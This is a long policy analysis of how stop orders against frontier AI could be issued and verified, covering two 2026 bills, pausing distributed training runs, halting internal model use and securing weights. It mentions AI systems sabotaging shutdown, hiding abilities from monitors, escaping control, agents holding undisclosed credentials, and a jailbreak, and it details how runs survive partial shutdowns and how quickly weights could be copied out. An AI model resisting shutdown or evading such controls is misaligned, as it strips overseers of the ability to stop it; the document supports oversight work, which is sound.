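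Compliance with the order was also unusually easy to confirm. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was gone, and neither Anthropic's statements nor the press accounts mention an inspection. Training runs and models used only by the developer's staff have no customers who would notice if they continued, so officials would have to rely on the developer's word or find another way to check.

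The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued more broadly that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his argument.

### Two bills that would set a procedure

On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would give the government explicit power to issue such orders. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, broadly covers oversight of frontier developers, and section 8 addresses emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, focuses on the ability to shut a system down. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export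 law" in June.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence |
| What the order can stop | Development, release and internal use | Inference, user access or the whole system; the list does not include training |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
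| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Built-in ability to shut down | No requirement | Required |
| Checking compliance | No procedure | Audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

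Only the FRONTIER Act would clearly let the government stop a training run. An order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer, and it would have to include a timeline for compliance. It would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer continue, which would presumably include a cloud provider that kept the job running. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs or weights, so a developer could not escape the order by fine-tuning the last checkpoint and renaming the result.

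The definition of a frontier model may not cover a training run in its first days, because it refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The run calculated earlier, which uses 10²⁷ operations over 116 days, would not pass that threshold until about the twelfth day. On a literal reading, the Secretary might have to wait until then to act, although the bill's definition of a developer includes companies that have only begun to train such a model.

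To issue an order, the Secretary would also need to find a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model providing weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. In a case like the one in June, evidence that older models could provide the same help would bear directly on whether the order was justified.

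The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request. A final order would require a full written finding, and each renewal would require a new one. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, a statement Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions.

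The FRONTIER Act would also give officials a more regular source of warnings than an investor's chance remark. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors with access to unredacted records. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

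The AI Kill Switch Act does more to ensure that companies can carry out an order and that the government can check the result. Companies would have to have a means of shutdown in place before any emergency. After a company confirmed that it had complied, the Department of Homeland Security would have to verify this. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and would normally get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill does not specify when a shutdown should end.

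Under the bill, the department could act only after a system had sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, hidden its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, escaped control, or unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbreak that researchers found and reported does not obviously fit any of these, so the bill might not have authorized the June order that its sponsors cite. The incident must also occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, the sponsors' other example, began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

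The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. Section 8 would be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Even if Congress fixed that conflict, the inspections would apply only to orders under the Kill Switch Act, not to a section 8 order to halt training.

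In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier criticize lawmakers for leaving it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Each of these two bills names an official, but the rest of the criticism has more force because neither bill explains how soon a danger must be to count as "impending" or exactly which processes and copies a company must halt when it shuts a system down. Separately, an opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory shutdown controls could become new weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

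Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but the new text was not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast.

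## Pausing and terminating a distributed training run

Developers often stop and restart large training runs because hardware fails. They have written software that saves a run's progress, ends the job and starts it again, and several have published records of how often their runs stop. A developer that meant to obey a stop order would use the same software.

### How a synchronized run works

A training run is a long series of short steps. In each step, every accelerator takes a share of a fresh batch of training data and runs the forward and backward passes described earlier to compute gradients, which indicate how to change the weights. The accelerators then combine their gradients and all use the same result to update the weights. No accelerator can start the next step until all of them have finished combining their gradients (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization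 for AI Training Datacenters*). A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's runs on about 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so each copy of it is split across a group of them, often thousands. If one accelerator fails, its piece of the model becomes unavailable and the others stall because they don't receive its gradients. In the conventional design, monitoring software eventually detects the stall, replaces the faulty machine and restarts the entire job from the last checkpoint.

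Meta's checkpoints store the weights, the optimizer state, and the run's position in its training data, so that a resumed run doesn't skip or repeat data. The accelerators write a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

### Failures and automatic restarts

The best-known record of training failures comes from Meta's Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times.

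Later runs are larger and fail more often. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour while Google was training the model of that name. The run still spent 93% of its time on useful work, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*.

| Run | Accelerators | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
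|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 16,000 | 419 unexpected ones in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | Several groups of 8,960 | Several an hour | 93% |
| Recurring Meta job (2026) | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, restarting the whole job (2026) | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, restarting only the affected part (2026) | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

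Developers are abandoning the conventional design because restarting everything at 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes for training (the 44% in the table). Salpekar and colleagues therefore keep 10 to 20 copies of the model in the cluster. When a machine fails, only the copy it belongs to restarts, while the others continue. The restarted copy then fetches the current state from a healthy one.

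Software that recovers from broken machines will also try to recover from a deliberate but partial shutdown. If officials switched off a few racks, a conventional run would halt only until the software found replacements, and one of the newer designs would hardly slow down. Killing the job's processes may not be enough either. As *MoFa* (2025) describes, when a job ends abnormally for unknown reasons, the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, finds machines for it and restarts it. ByteDance's system identified more than 44,000 failures in three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), so one more sudden halt would not stand out. Whoever stops a run has to cancel the job in the scheduler or turn off the automatic restart.

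### An orderly pause

To pause a run in an orderly way, an engineer with the right access tells the scheduler to end the job. The scheduler signals the job, which finishes its current step and writes a last checkpoint. The processes then exit, and the scheduler makes the machines available for other jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that added this kind of shutdown after an earlier run lost a lot of progress to restarts. A later run, of a model with 123 billion weights, lost much less, partly because the team also saved checkpoints more often.

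Finishing the current training step takes seconds. Writing a full checkpoint on a large system takes several minutes, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). An orderly pause should therefore take minutes, although this is an estimate from the separate stages and not a timed shutdown. Restarting is almost as quick if the same machines are still available. Meta's 10-minute restart on 100,000 GPUs includes about 200 seconds to reconnect them and several minutes for an unusually slow first step.

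A pause harms the developer mainly by leaving hardware idle. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators loses 2.4 million accelerator-hours each day it is idle. But the scheduler has released the machines, so the developer could use them for other work, including a different training run. If officials want to prevent that, the order has to prohibit it explicitly.

### An abrupt cut

If someone kills the processes or cuts the power without warning, the run loses whatever it has done since the last checkpoint. The amount lost depends on how often the developer saves. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat after a failure but takes more time in writing checkpoints.

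Suppose that training stands still for a time *s* during each save, that failures occur on average every *M*, and that the developer saves at intervals of *T*. Saving then takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the time. A failure falls on average halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work, so repeated work takes up a fraction *T*/2*M*. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

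*T* = √(2*sM*).

Young derived this approximation in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) and applied it to an IBM mainframe. The machine needed 15 seconds to save and failed about every 15 hours, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), from Meta, found the formula accurate to within about 5% for simulated jobs on 8,000 GPUs.

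With a save time of 1 minute and a failure every 3 hours, about the rate in the Llama 3 run, the best interval is

√(2 × 1 × 180) = √360 ≈ 19 minutes.

An abrupt cut would then destroy about 9.5 minutes of work on average. On 100,000 accelerators, that is roughly 16,000 accelerator-hours, or less than 0.006% of the 116-day run calculated earlier.

Real checkpoint intervals can be shorter or longer than in this example. At Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes, the same save time gives a best interval of only 6 minutes. Many systems also write most of the checkpoint in the background, pausing training for only a few seconds, which shortens the best interval further. But Meta can leave 33 minutes between permanent checkpoints because its machines recover from ordinary failures by copying from one another. Cutting off the whole cluster would make this copying impossible and lose about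 17 minutes of work on average, or 28,000 accelerator-hours. The developers of Ling-1T, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

Measured losses fit the assumption that a failure destroys, on average, half a checkpoint interval of work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 abnormal endings of a 504-GPU training run that saved every 2.2 hours in its main phase. The average loss was 0.98 hours, slightly less than half the interval. Stopping a run in the middle of a save could lose more work, because the run would have to go back to the previous complete checkpoint. But stopping a run is technically easy, and even one that saves as rarely as this would normally lose only an hour or two out of weeks or months of training.

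### The drop in power

When a large training job stops suddenly, most of its electricity demand disappears just as suddenly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions sudden changes of tens of megawatts when an entire job starts or shuts down. Larger clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a measurement by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, on a 50-megawatt section of a training site. Demand there changed at a peak rate equivalent to about half the section's load in a quarter of a second.

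Swings like these can disturb the grid, so utilities may limit how fast a site's demand can fall. An operator can comply by shutting machines down in groups. Choukse and colleagues describe a setting on Nvidia's GB200 accelerators that controls how quickly power falls, and another that holds an accelerator at a minimum power level for a while after its work ends. Operators can use these controls in an orderly stop, but not when the power supply is suddenly lost. With these controls, a site may keep drawing a lot of power briefly after training ends, so an electricity meter wouldn't show exactly when training stopped.

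Some developers smooth out the swings in power demand during training as well. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs that performs meaningless calculations whenever the real work pauses. This slows training by less than 3% and completely removes the pulses from the site's power demand. Meta did it to protect the grid and its own equipment, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham proposed detecting training runs by looking for those pulses in a site's electricity supply. Their detector might therefore miss a run that the developer had not tried to hide.

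### What termination adds

Like a pause, a termination starts with ending the job. The developer then has to remove everything it could use to continue the run, which takes much longer because the copies are numerous and scattered. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the developers of K2, a fairly small model with 65 billion weights, saved 360 checkpoints from a single run. Developers also use older checkpoints for other purposes. Meta averaged several to produce the final pre-trained version of Llama 3, then started post-training from the result. A developer therefore has to search the storage of every team that worked with the model, as well as the directory where the run saved its progress.

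Copies of the model also sit in the machines' memory. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google kept spare copies there while training the first Gemini models so that it could recover quickly from failures. Cutting the power erases ordinary memory, but an orderly shutdown of the run that leaves the machines on may not, so a termination should include restarting them.

Deleting the optimizer state alone would achieve little, because the developer could still use the weights and train them further, though less smoothly at first. Deleting both the weights and the optimizer state would force the developer to repeat the computation, which would take about 139 million accelerator-hours if the 116-day run had ended halfway through. That is nearly 9,000 times the average loss from the abrupt cut in the example.

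The developer could still rebuild the model if it kept the training code, the settings and the data. Jouppi and colleagues list strict repeatability, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, among the main features of Google's training systems. Engineers want repeatability for finding faults, but it would also help them recreate a deleted model. Rebuilding it would take about as much hardware and time as the first run, so it would be just as visible to officials. To prevent this, a government could order the developer to delete the code and data too, but other projects probably depend on them, and the staff would still remember what had worked.

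After a run is stopped, a developer could also train a new model on text that the stopped model has already produced. While developing Llama 3, Meta used its best intermediate models to generate training data for later ones. The FRONTIER Act's provision on later models could cover such training.

### Runs across several sites

Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centers at once, combining their results at every step. Losing one site would leave the others waiting if the software did not adapt, but Google's software responds to a local failure by continuing with fewer accelerators. Each interruption delays the run by tens of seconds, after which it proceeds at about 97% of its normal speed until the missing part returns. Those figures are for the loss of a small part of one site. Losing a whole data center would slow the run much more but might not end it. Meta's newer design has a similar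 effect because it places complete copies of the model in different buildings.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a training method that divides the accelerators into "learners", groups that each train a separate copy of the model without waiting for one another. A central program regularly collects updates from the learners, merges them and sends back the result. It needs only a minimum number of learners to respond and leaves out any that are slow or offline.

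In simulations of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, a run with 16 learners spent 86% of its time on useful work. A conventional run spent 40% if it could continue with fewer chips and 18% if it had to wait for repairs. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that the result matched training in a single data center. A frontier model is far larger, so the experiment doesn't establish that developers could train one this way.

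If developers could train a frontier model with separate learners at several sites, stopping a run from the outside would become much harder. Cutting the links between sites would prevent the learners from merging their work, but each would continue to train its own copy. Shutting down the central program would probably have the same result, because the learners don't wait for it. Officials would have to stop every site, and the sites might belong to different companies in different states or countries. The developer could still cancel the job everywhere at once, so its cooperation would be more valuable.

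### Reinforcement learning with separate machines

In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate text for scoring and the machines that update the weights can also work independently. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a failure on one side doesn't stop the other, and a generating machine can replace a broken training machine. In a test on 256 GPUs, the researchers deliberately caused failures in the training machines at about 10% of the steps. Their system spent over 80% of its time on useful work, compared with 60% for ByteDance's, which restarts the whole job after a failure.

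A developer could easily comply with an order that covered only the machines updating the weights, but training might stop for only minutes, because the recovery software could turn some of the generating machines into replacements. The generating machines hold recent weights, which they can pass to one another, so a termination has to include them. The system also depends on ordinary servers that manage requests and run the model's tools. Cancelling the entire job in the scheduler stops all of these machines together.

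An abrupt stop can destroy more work in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because a single step may last minutes or even hours. Chen and colleagues save a checkpoint after every step, which pauses training for less than five seconds, but an abrupt stop would still destroy the text generated during the step in progress.

Whether such a run has stopped is also harder to tell from the hardware. A generating machine may leave its accelerators idle while it waits for a tool to finish, such as a program that tests the model's code. Chen and colleagues found that fault detectors designed for pre-training wrongly flagged healthy machines as broken because of this idle time. An inspector who looked only at accelerator activity could similarly conclude that a waiting job had ended.

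## Stopping the use of a trained model inside its developer

Cancelling a training job doesn't affect the models a developer has already finished. Employees can still use them to write code, analyze experiments and prepare the next run, so a company that has obeyed an order to stop training may still be making progress toward a more capable model. Stopping the training of a successor also doesn't help if officials are worried about what a finished model is doing inside the company. To stop internal use, an order has to cover it explicitly, which the FRONTIER Act would allow. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models but did not bar the company from running them.

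### How much research the models do

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. By 2026 models at this stage were doing a substantial part of the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of delegated research tasks its agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

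The agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). People still direct much of the work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of the year needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

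Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and in October for 5.7 per researcher. These figures measure running time, not useful results, but they roughly indicate how much activity a stop would interrupt.

Anthropic similarly reports that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A model "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought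 AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. If METR is right, a developer that had to stop training but could still use its finished models would keep most of that advantage in its remaining research.

Developers would feel the loss of these models. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Developers would also have less human support to fall back on, because agents have replaced some of it. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

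The engineers who would carry out a stop order may depend on agents too, for example to find out which jobs are running on a cluster. But if the order concerns a model that might resist or deceive its operators, they can't rely on that model to help shut itself down, so they need a procedure that people can follow without it.

### From a request to the serving machines

Developers publish little about their internal systems, but large AI services generally have the same main parts. An employee types a request into a chat window or coding tool, or an agent's program sends one automatically. The request carries a credential, such as a login token or a key, that identifies the person or program behind it. The request first goes to an access gateway, a server that checks the credential, looks up which models its holder may use, and passes the request to the machines that serve the chosen model.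 A scheduler queues the request, and the serving machines, which already hold the weights in memory, generate the output and send it back.

For an agent, this is one turn of a loop that may repeat thousands of times. Besides the model, an agent includes an ordinary program that runs on other servers and sends the model its task and a record of the work so far. The program carries out the action specified in the model's output, such as editing a file or starting an experiment, adds the result to the record, and sends another request. The record and the half-finished files are stored with the program, not on the accelerators, so the agent's work can survive a shutdown of the serving machines. It can resume when they come back, or sooner if the program switches to another model.

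The scheduler also keeps the model available. An operator sets how many copies to run, and the scheduler replaces any that fail, as it does with failed training jobs.

A developer can interrupt this path at several points.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke access for employees and agents | New requests from those accounts | Requests in progress, and accounts that the developer has overlooked |
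| Remove the model from the gateway | All requests that go through the gateway | Jobs that load the weights directly, such as tests and reinforcement learning |
| End the serving jobs in the scheduler | Every copy that the scheduler controls | Copies on other clusters, and agents that switch to another model |
| Withdraw the credentials that agents hold | The agents' access to code, data and computing | Experiments and other programs that the agents have already started |

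Removing the model from the gateway is probably the quickest way to stop most internal use, because one engineer with the right access can do it by changing a setting. But the machines still have the weights loaded, so the change is just as quick to reverse. Ending the serving jobs is more thorough but takes longer. The operator has to set the number of copies to zero, because the scheduler would replace any copy that was only killed.

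Withdrawing an agent's credentials first matters most when the agent is doing damage, because it limits what the agent can do while engineers track down the serving jobs. The credentials might include passwords for the company's code, keys to its cloud accounts and permission to start jobs on a cluster. The weakness of this step, according to Colgan and colleagues, is that an agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about. The developer therefore has to search its records for accounts the agent created as well as accounts it was given.

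Experiments can keep running after the model that started them has been shut down. For example, a training job that an agent started on 500 accelerators may run for days without the agent. If the government wants to stop the agent's work as well as the agent, the order has to cover the jobs the agent started.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI has voluntarily carried out parts of such a stop. In 2026 it gave some staff access to an unreleased model that could work unsupervised for hours, days or even weeks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused internal access after observing unwanted behavior that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI later restored limited access with new safeguards, including a monitor that can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

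thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that the pause meant taking down a "well loved" system "at expense to internal acceleration". The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a popular internal tool when its managers want to. But OpenAI chose the timing and scope itself, and it did not report how long the withdrawal took or how it dealt with sessions already in progress.

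A broader interruption followed on July 20, while OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident. The company shut down the service that supplied its training work with containers, which are isolated software environments for running programs, and later restored it with many more restrictions. For about two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Some other research resumed earlier under stronger controls.

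On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work with it to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing that models of Astra's class used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Those percentages are enough to estimate how much the restriction reduced the total. If Astra-class models had been using an amount *A* and the other models an amount *B*, then

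0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*,

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The figures come from one week at one company and cover training and experiments, not everyday requests to a finished model. But employees and agents could probably switch models for everyday work at least as easily. If the order is meant to stop the use of a dangerous model, moving its work to safer models is a good outcome. But if the government wants to slow the developer's research, an order naming a single model may achieve very little, since staff could use the company's older models or another company's.

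### Why a continued internal use is hard to notice

If only employees use a model, there are no customers who would notice whether the developer has switched it off. The employees would know, but many of them would have reasons to want it back.

Nor does serving a single copy need much hardware. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, about the size of the leading open ones. Two ordinary servers with eight accelerators each would leave some memory for handling requests. At the 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator estimated earlier, they would need

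16 × 1.5 to 2 = 24 to 32 kilowatts,

compared with 150,000 to 200,000 kilowatts for the example training run. Developers don't disclose the size of their best models, but even one ten times larger would need only about 160 such accelerators. Newer accelerators have more memory, so a single rack may be enough. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to serve a frontier model are consequently more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

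A remnant of this size could let a small team keep using the model for its most important work, or keep one especially capable agent running, but it couldn't support the thousands of agents that a large research organization might run at once. It could easily be in a building full of machines lawfully serving other models to the public. Neither the building's electricity use nor its outside network traffic would reliably show which model was answering requests from staff.

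Even a developer that is trying to comply may fail to stop all use of a model. Several versions may be in use at once: an early one that a research team prefers, a later one with more safeguards, and others that teams have adapted for coding or testing. Removing one name from the gateway leaves the rest available. If the developer has also released the model, employees might reach it through a cloud provider's service, as any customer could. A paused agent's program may also try to use the model again hours or days later, and succeed if anyone has restored it by then. The developer should therefore cancel the agents' programs as well as the serving jobs, and check again after the first shutdown.

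Outsiders currently depend on developers for nearly everything they know about internal use. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the assessment was published, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Such confidentiality needn't prevent an inspector from checking whether internal use has stopped, since METR saw the evidence that was withheld from the public.

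Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public measures of how much research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing among different uses. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. Both would make a stop easier to check. If officials already knew how many hours agents ran in a normal week, they could see whether the number fell after an order. Evaluators who already worked inside the company would know where to look. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

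### What an order should exempt

A complete ban on running a model could prevent the work needed to make it safe. OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying internal tasks on which the paused model had misbehaved. This test, like the June tests of Fable 5's safeguards, required running a model that was otherwise unavailable. An order that sets conditions for resuming use therefore needs to allow tests of whether the developer has met them.

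Diagnosing a fault may also require running the model. Engineers often need to reproduce an error in the exact version that made it, with the same instructions and tools, to find out what went wrong. A small group can do this on a few servers that have no connection to the company's other systems.

Defensive security work is harder to limit. If a model has found serious flaws in widely used software, stopping it abruptly could delay the repairs. The government seems to have taken this into account in June, when it let selected defenders resume using Mythos 5 before Fable 5 returned to the public. But searching for flaws to repair is much the same task as searching for flaws to exploit, and Anthropic's tests on the Fable 5 jailbreak suggest that defenders can often use another model. An exemption would be easier to justify for a specific repair that other models had failed to complete than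 for security work in general.

The only published figures on how a developer used a model during a pause come from OpenAI. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI did not give the exact share or say what the rest was used for, though it may have included work that had resumed under the new controls. Testing was therefore not the only use, even though the developer had chosen to pause for safety reasons.

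Exemptions can turn into continued use even if no one lies. In a realistic safety test, a model might fix real code or design an experiment, and the result may be good enough for the company to adopt. Engineers might ask the model to help diagnose a fault, then ask it about something else. An order could reduce this risk by prohibiting the developer from using the outputs of exempt work in its products, research or training data, except for the repairs and safety findings the exemption was meant to produce.

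A limit on the amount of use would also help, but a percentage can be misleading when use has grown so fast. OpenAI's use in October was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, eleven times the earlier level of about 0.5. An exemption for a tenth of October's use would allow 0.57 workdays per researcher, slightly more than before the increase, and with better models. A fixed number of accelerators, based on what the permitted tests need, would be a tighter limit.

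The developer could use the gateway to enforce these conditions by removing everyone's access, then restoring it only to named people for listed tasks, on separate machines and until a set date. Officials could compare the gateway's records of who used the model and how often with the hours the accelerators had run. A large difference would suggest that someone was using the model for something the order did not allow, or was bypassing the gateway.

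## Securing checkpoints and model weights

A developer that has ended a training run and withdrawn the model from its staff still has the files needed to resume training or restore access. The stop is therefore temporary unless someone controls every usable copy of those files. The government, a cloud provider or another outside custodian could do this, or the developer could do it under supervision.

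### Where the copies are

A run's latest checkpoints are normally stored close to the cluster, because the accelerators have to write them quickly. Developers also keep backups in other buildings or regions in case a site fails. Finished weights are on every group of serving machines, including those in partners' clouds.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, service to customers, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. The developer may have no way to reach a copy in the last setting. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

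Outside testers and contractors may use a model without having a copy of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests of Claude models in another company's evaluation environment. A tester can run such tests by sending requests to the developer's servers. In April 2026, contractors used an improperly obtained key to reach several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Withdrawing a credential ends that kind of access, but officials would still have to ask each partner whether it has a copy of the weights.

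To secure all of a developer's model weights, officials would need far more than a list of its public models. Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. The *Anthropic Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development activities. Officials could use records like these to find where engineers had copied a model, provided the engineers used the systems that keep the records.

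### How long a copy takes to move

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each one in 2 bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, it takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

A full checkpoint might take 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer uses. For a model with a trillion weights, that makes 14 terabytes, which takes about 3.1 hours to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

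| Copy | At 10 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Full checkpoint, 14 terabytes | 130 days | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |

Developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, but transfer time grows in proportion to size. Real transfers would usually be somewhat slower because other traffic shares the link. But someone who only wanted to run the model could halve the time by storing each weight in 1 byte, usually with little loss of quality.

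These times are short compared with the notice that officials gave in June 2026. The 90 minutes the government reportedly allowed Anthropic would have been enough to send out three copies of the example weights or about half of a full checkpoint. In the nine hours between that call and the shutdown, Anthropic could have sent 20 copies of the weights or nearly three full checkpoints. It had no reason to move anything because the order did not affect the weights, but a developer that expected to lose access to its model would have a reason to do so.

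If officials think a developer might hide a copy, they need to secure the files before or when they announce the order. The FRONTIER Act's exception to advance notice concerns imminent danger from the model, so it might not apply if the risk of copying were the only reason for secrecy. Secrecy also means that the engineers who know where the copies are can't help find them until someone tells them about the order, and it doesn't help with a copy that left the company months earlier.

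### Ways to secure a copy

Officials could combine several methods, each of which depends on different people and leaves different gaps.

| Method | Who must act | How officials could check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing storage accounts | Cloud provider, or the developer's storage administrators | Try to read or copy a file, and examine the access logs | Copies in other accounts, in machines' memory or on removable drives |
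| Sealing or transferring encryption keys | Whoever runs the key management system | Try to open an encrypted copy, and examine the key's records | Unencrypted copies, and keys that someone has already exported |
| Limiting outbound traffic | Data center operator, or the developer's network engineers | Attempt a transfer above the limit, and inspect the equipment that enforces it | Drives that people carry out, and copies already elsewhere |
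| Joint custody | The developer and an outside custodian | Confirm that neither can open the files alone | Copies made before the arrangement began |
| Supervised deletion | The developer's engineers, with inspectors present | Compare the storage with the inventory before and after | Copies that the developer did not declare |

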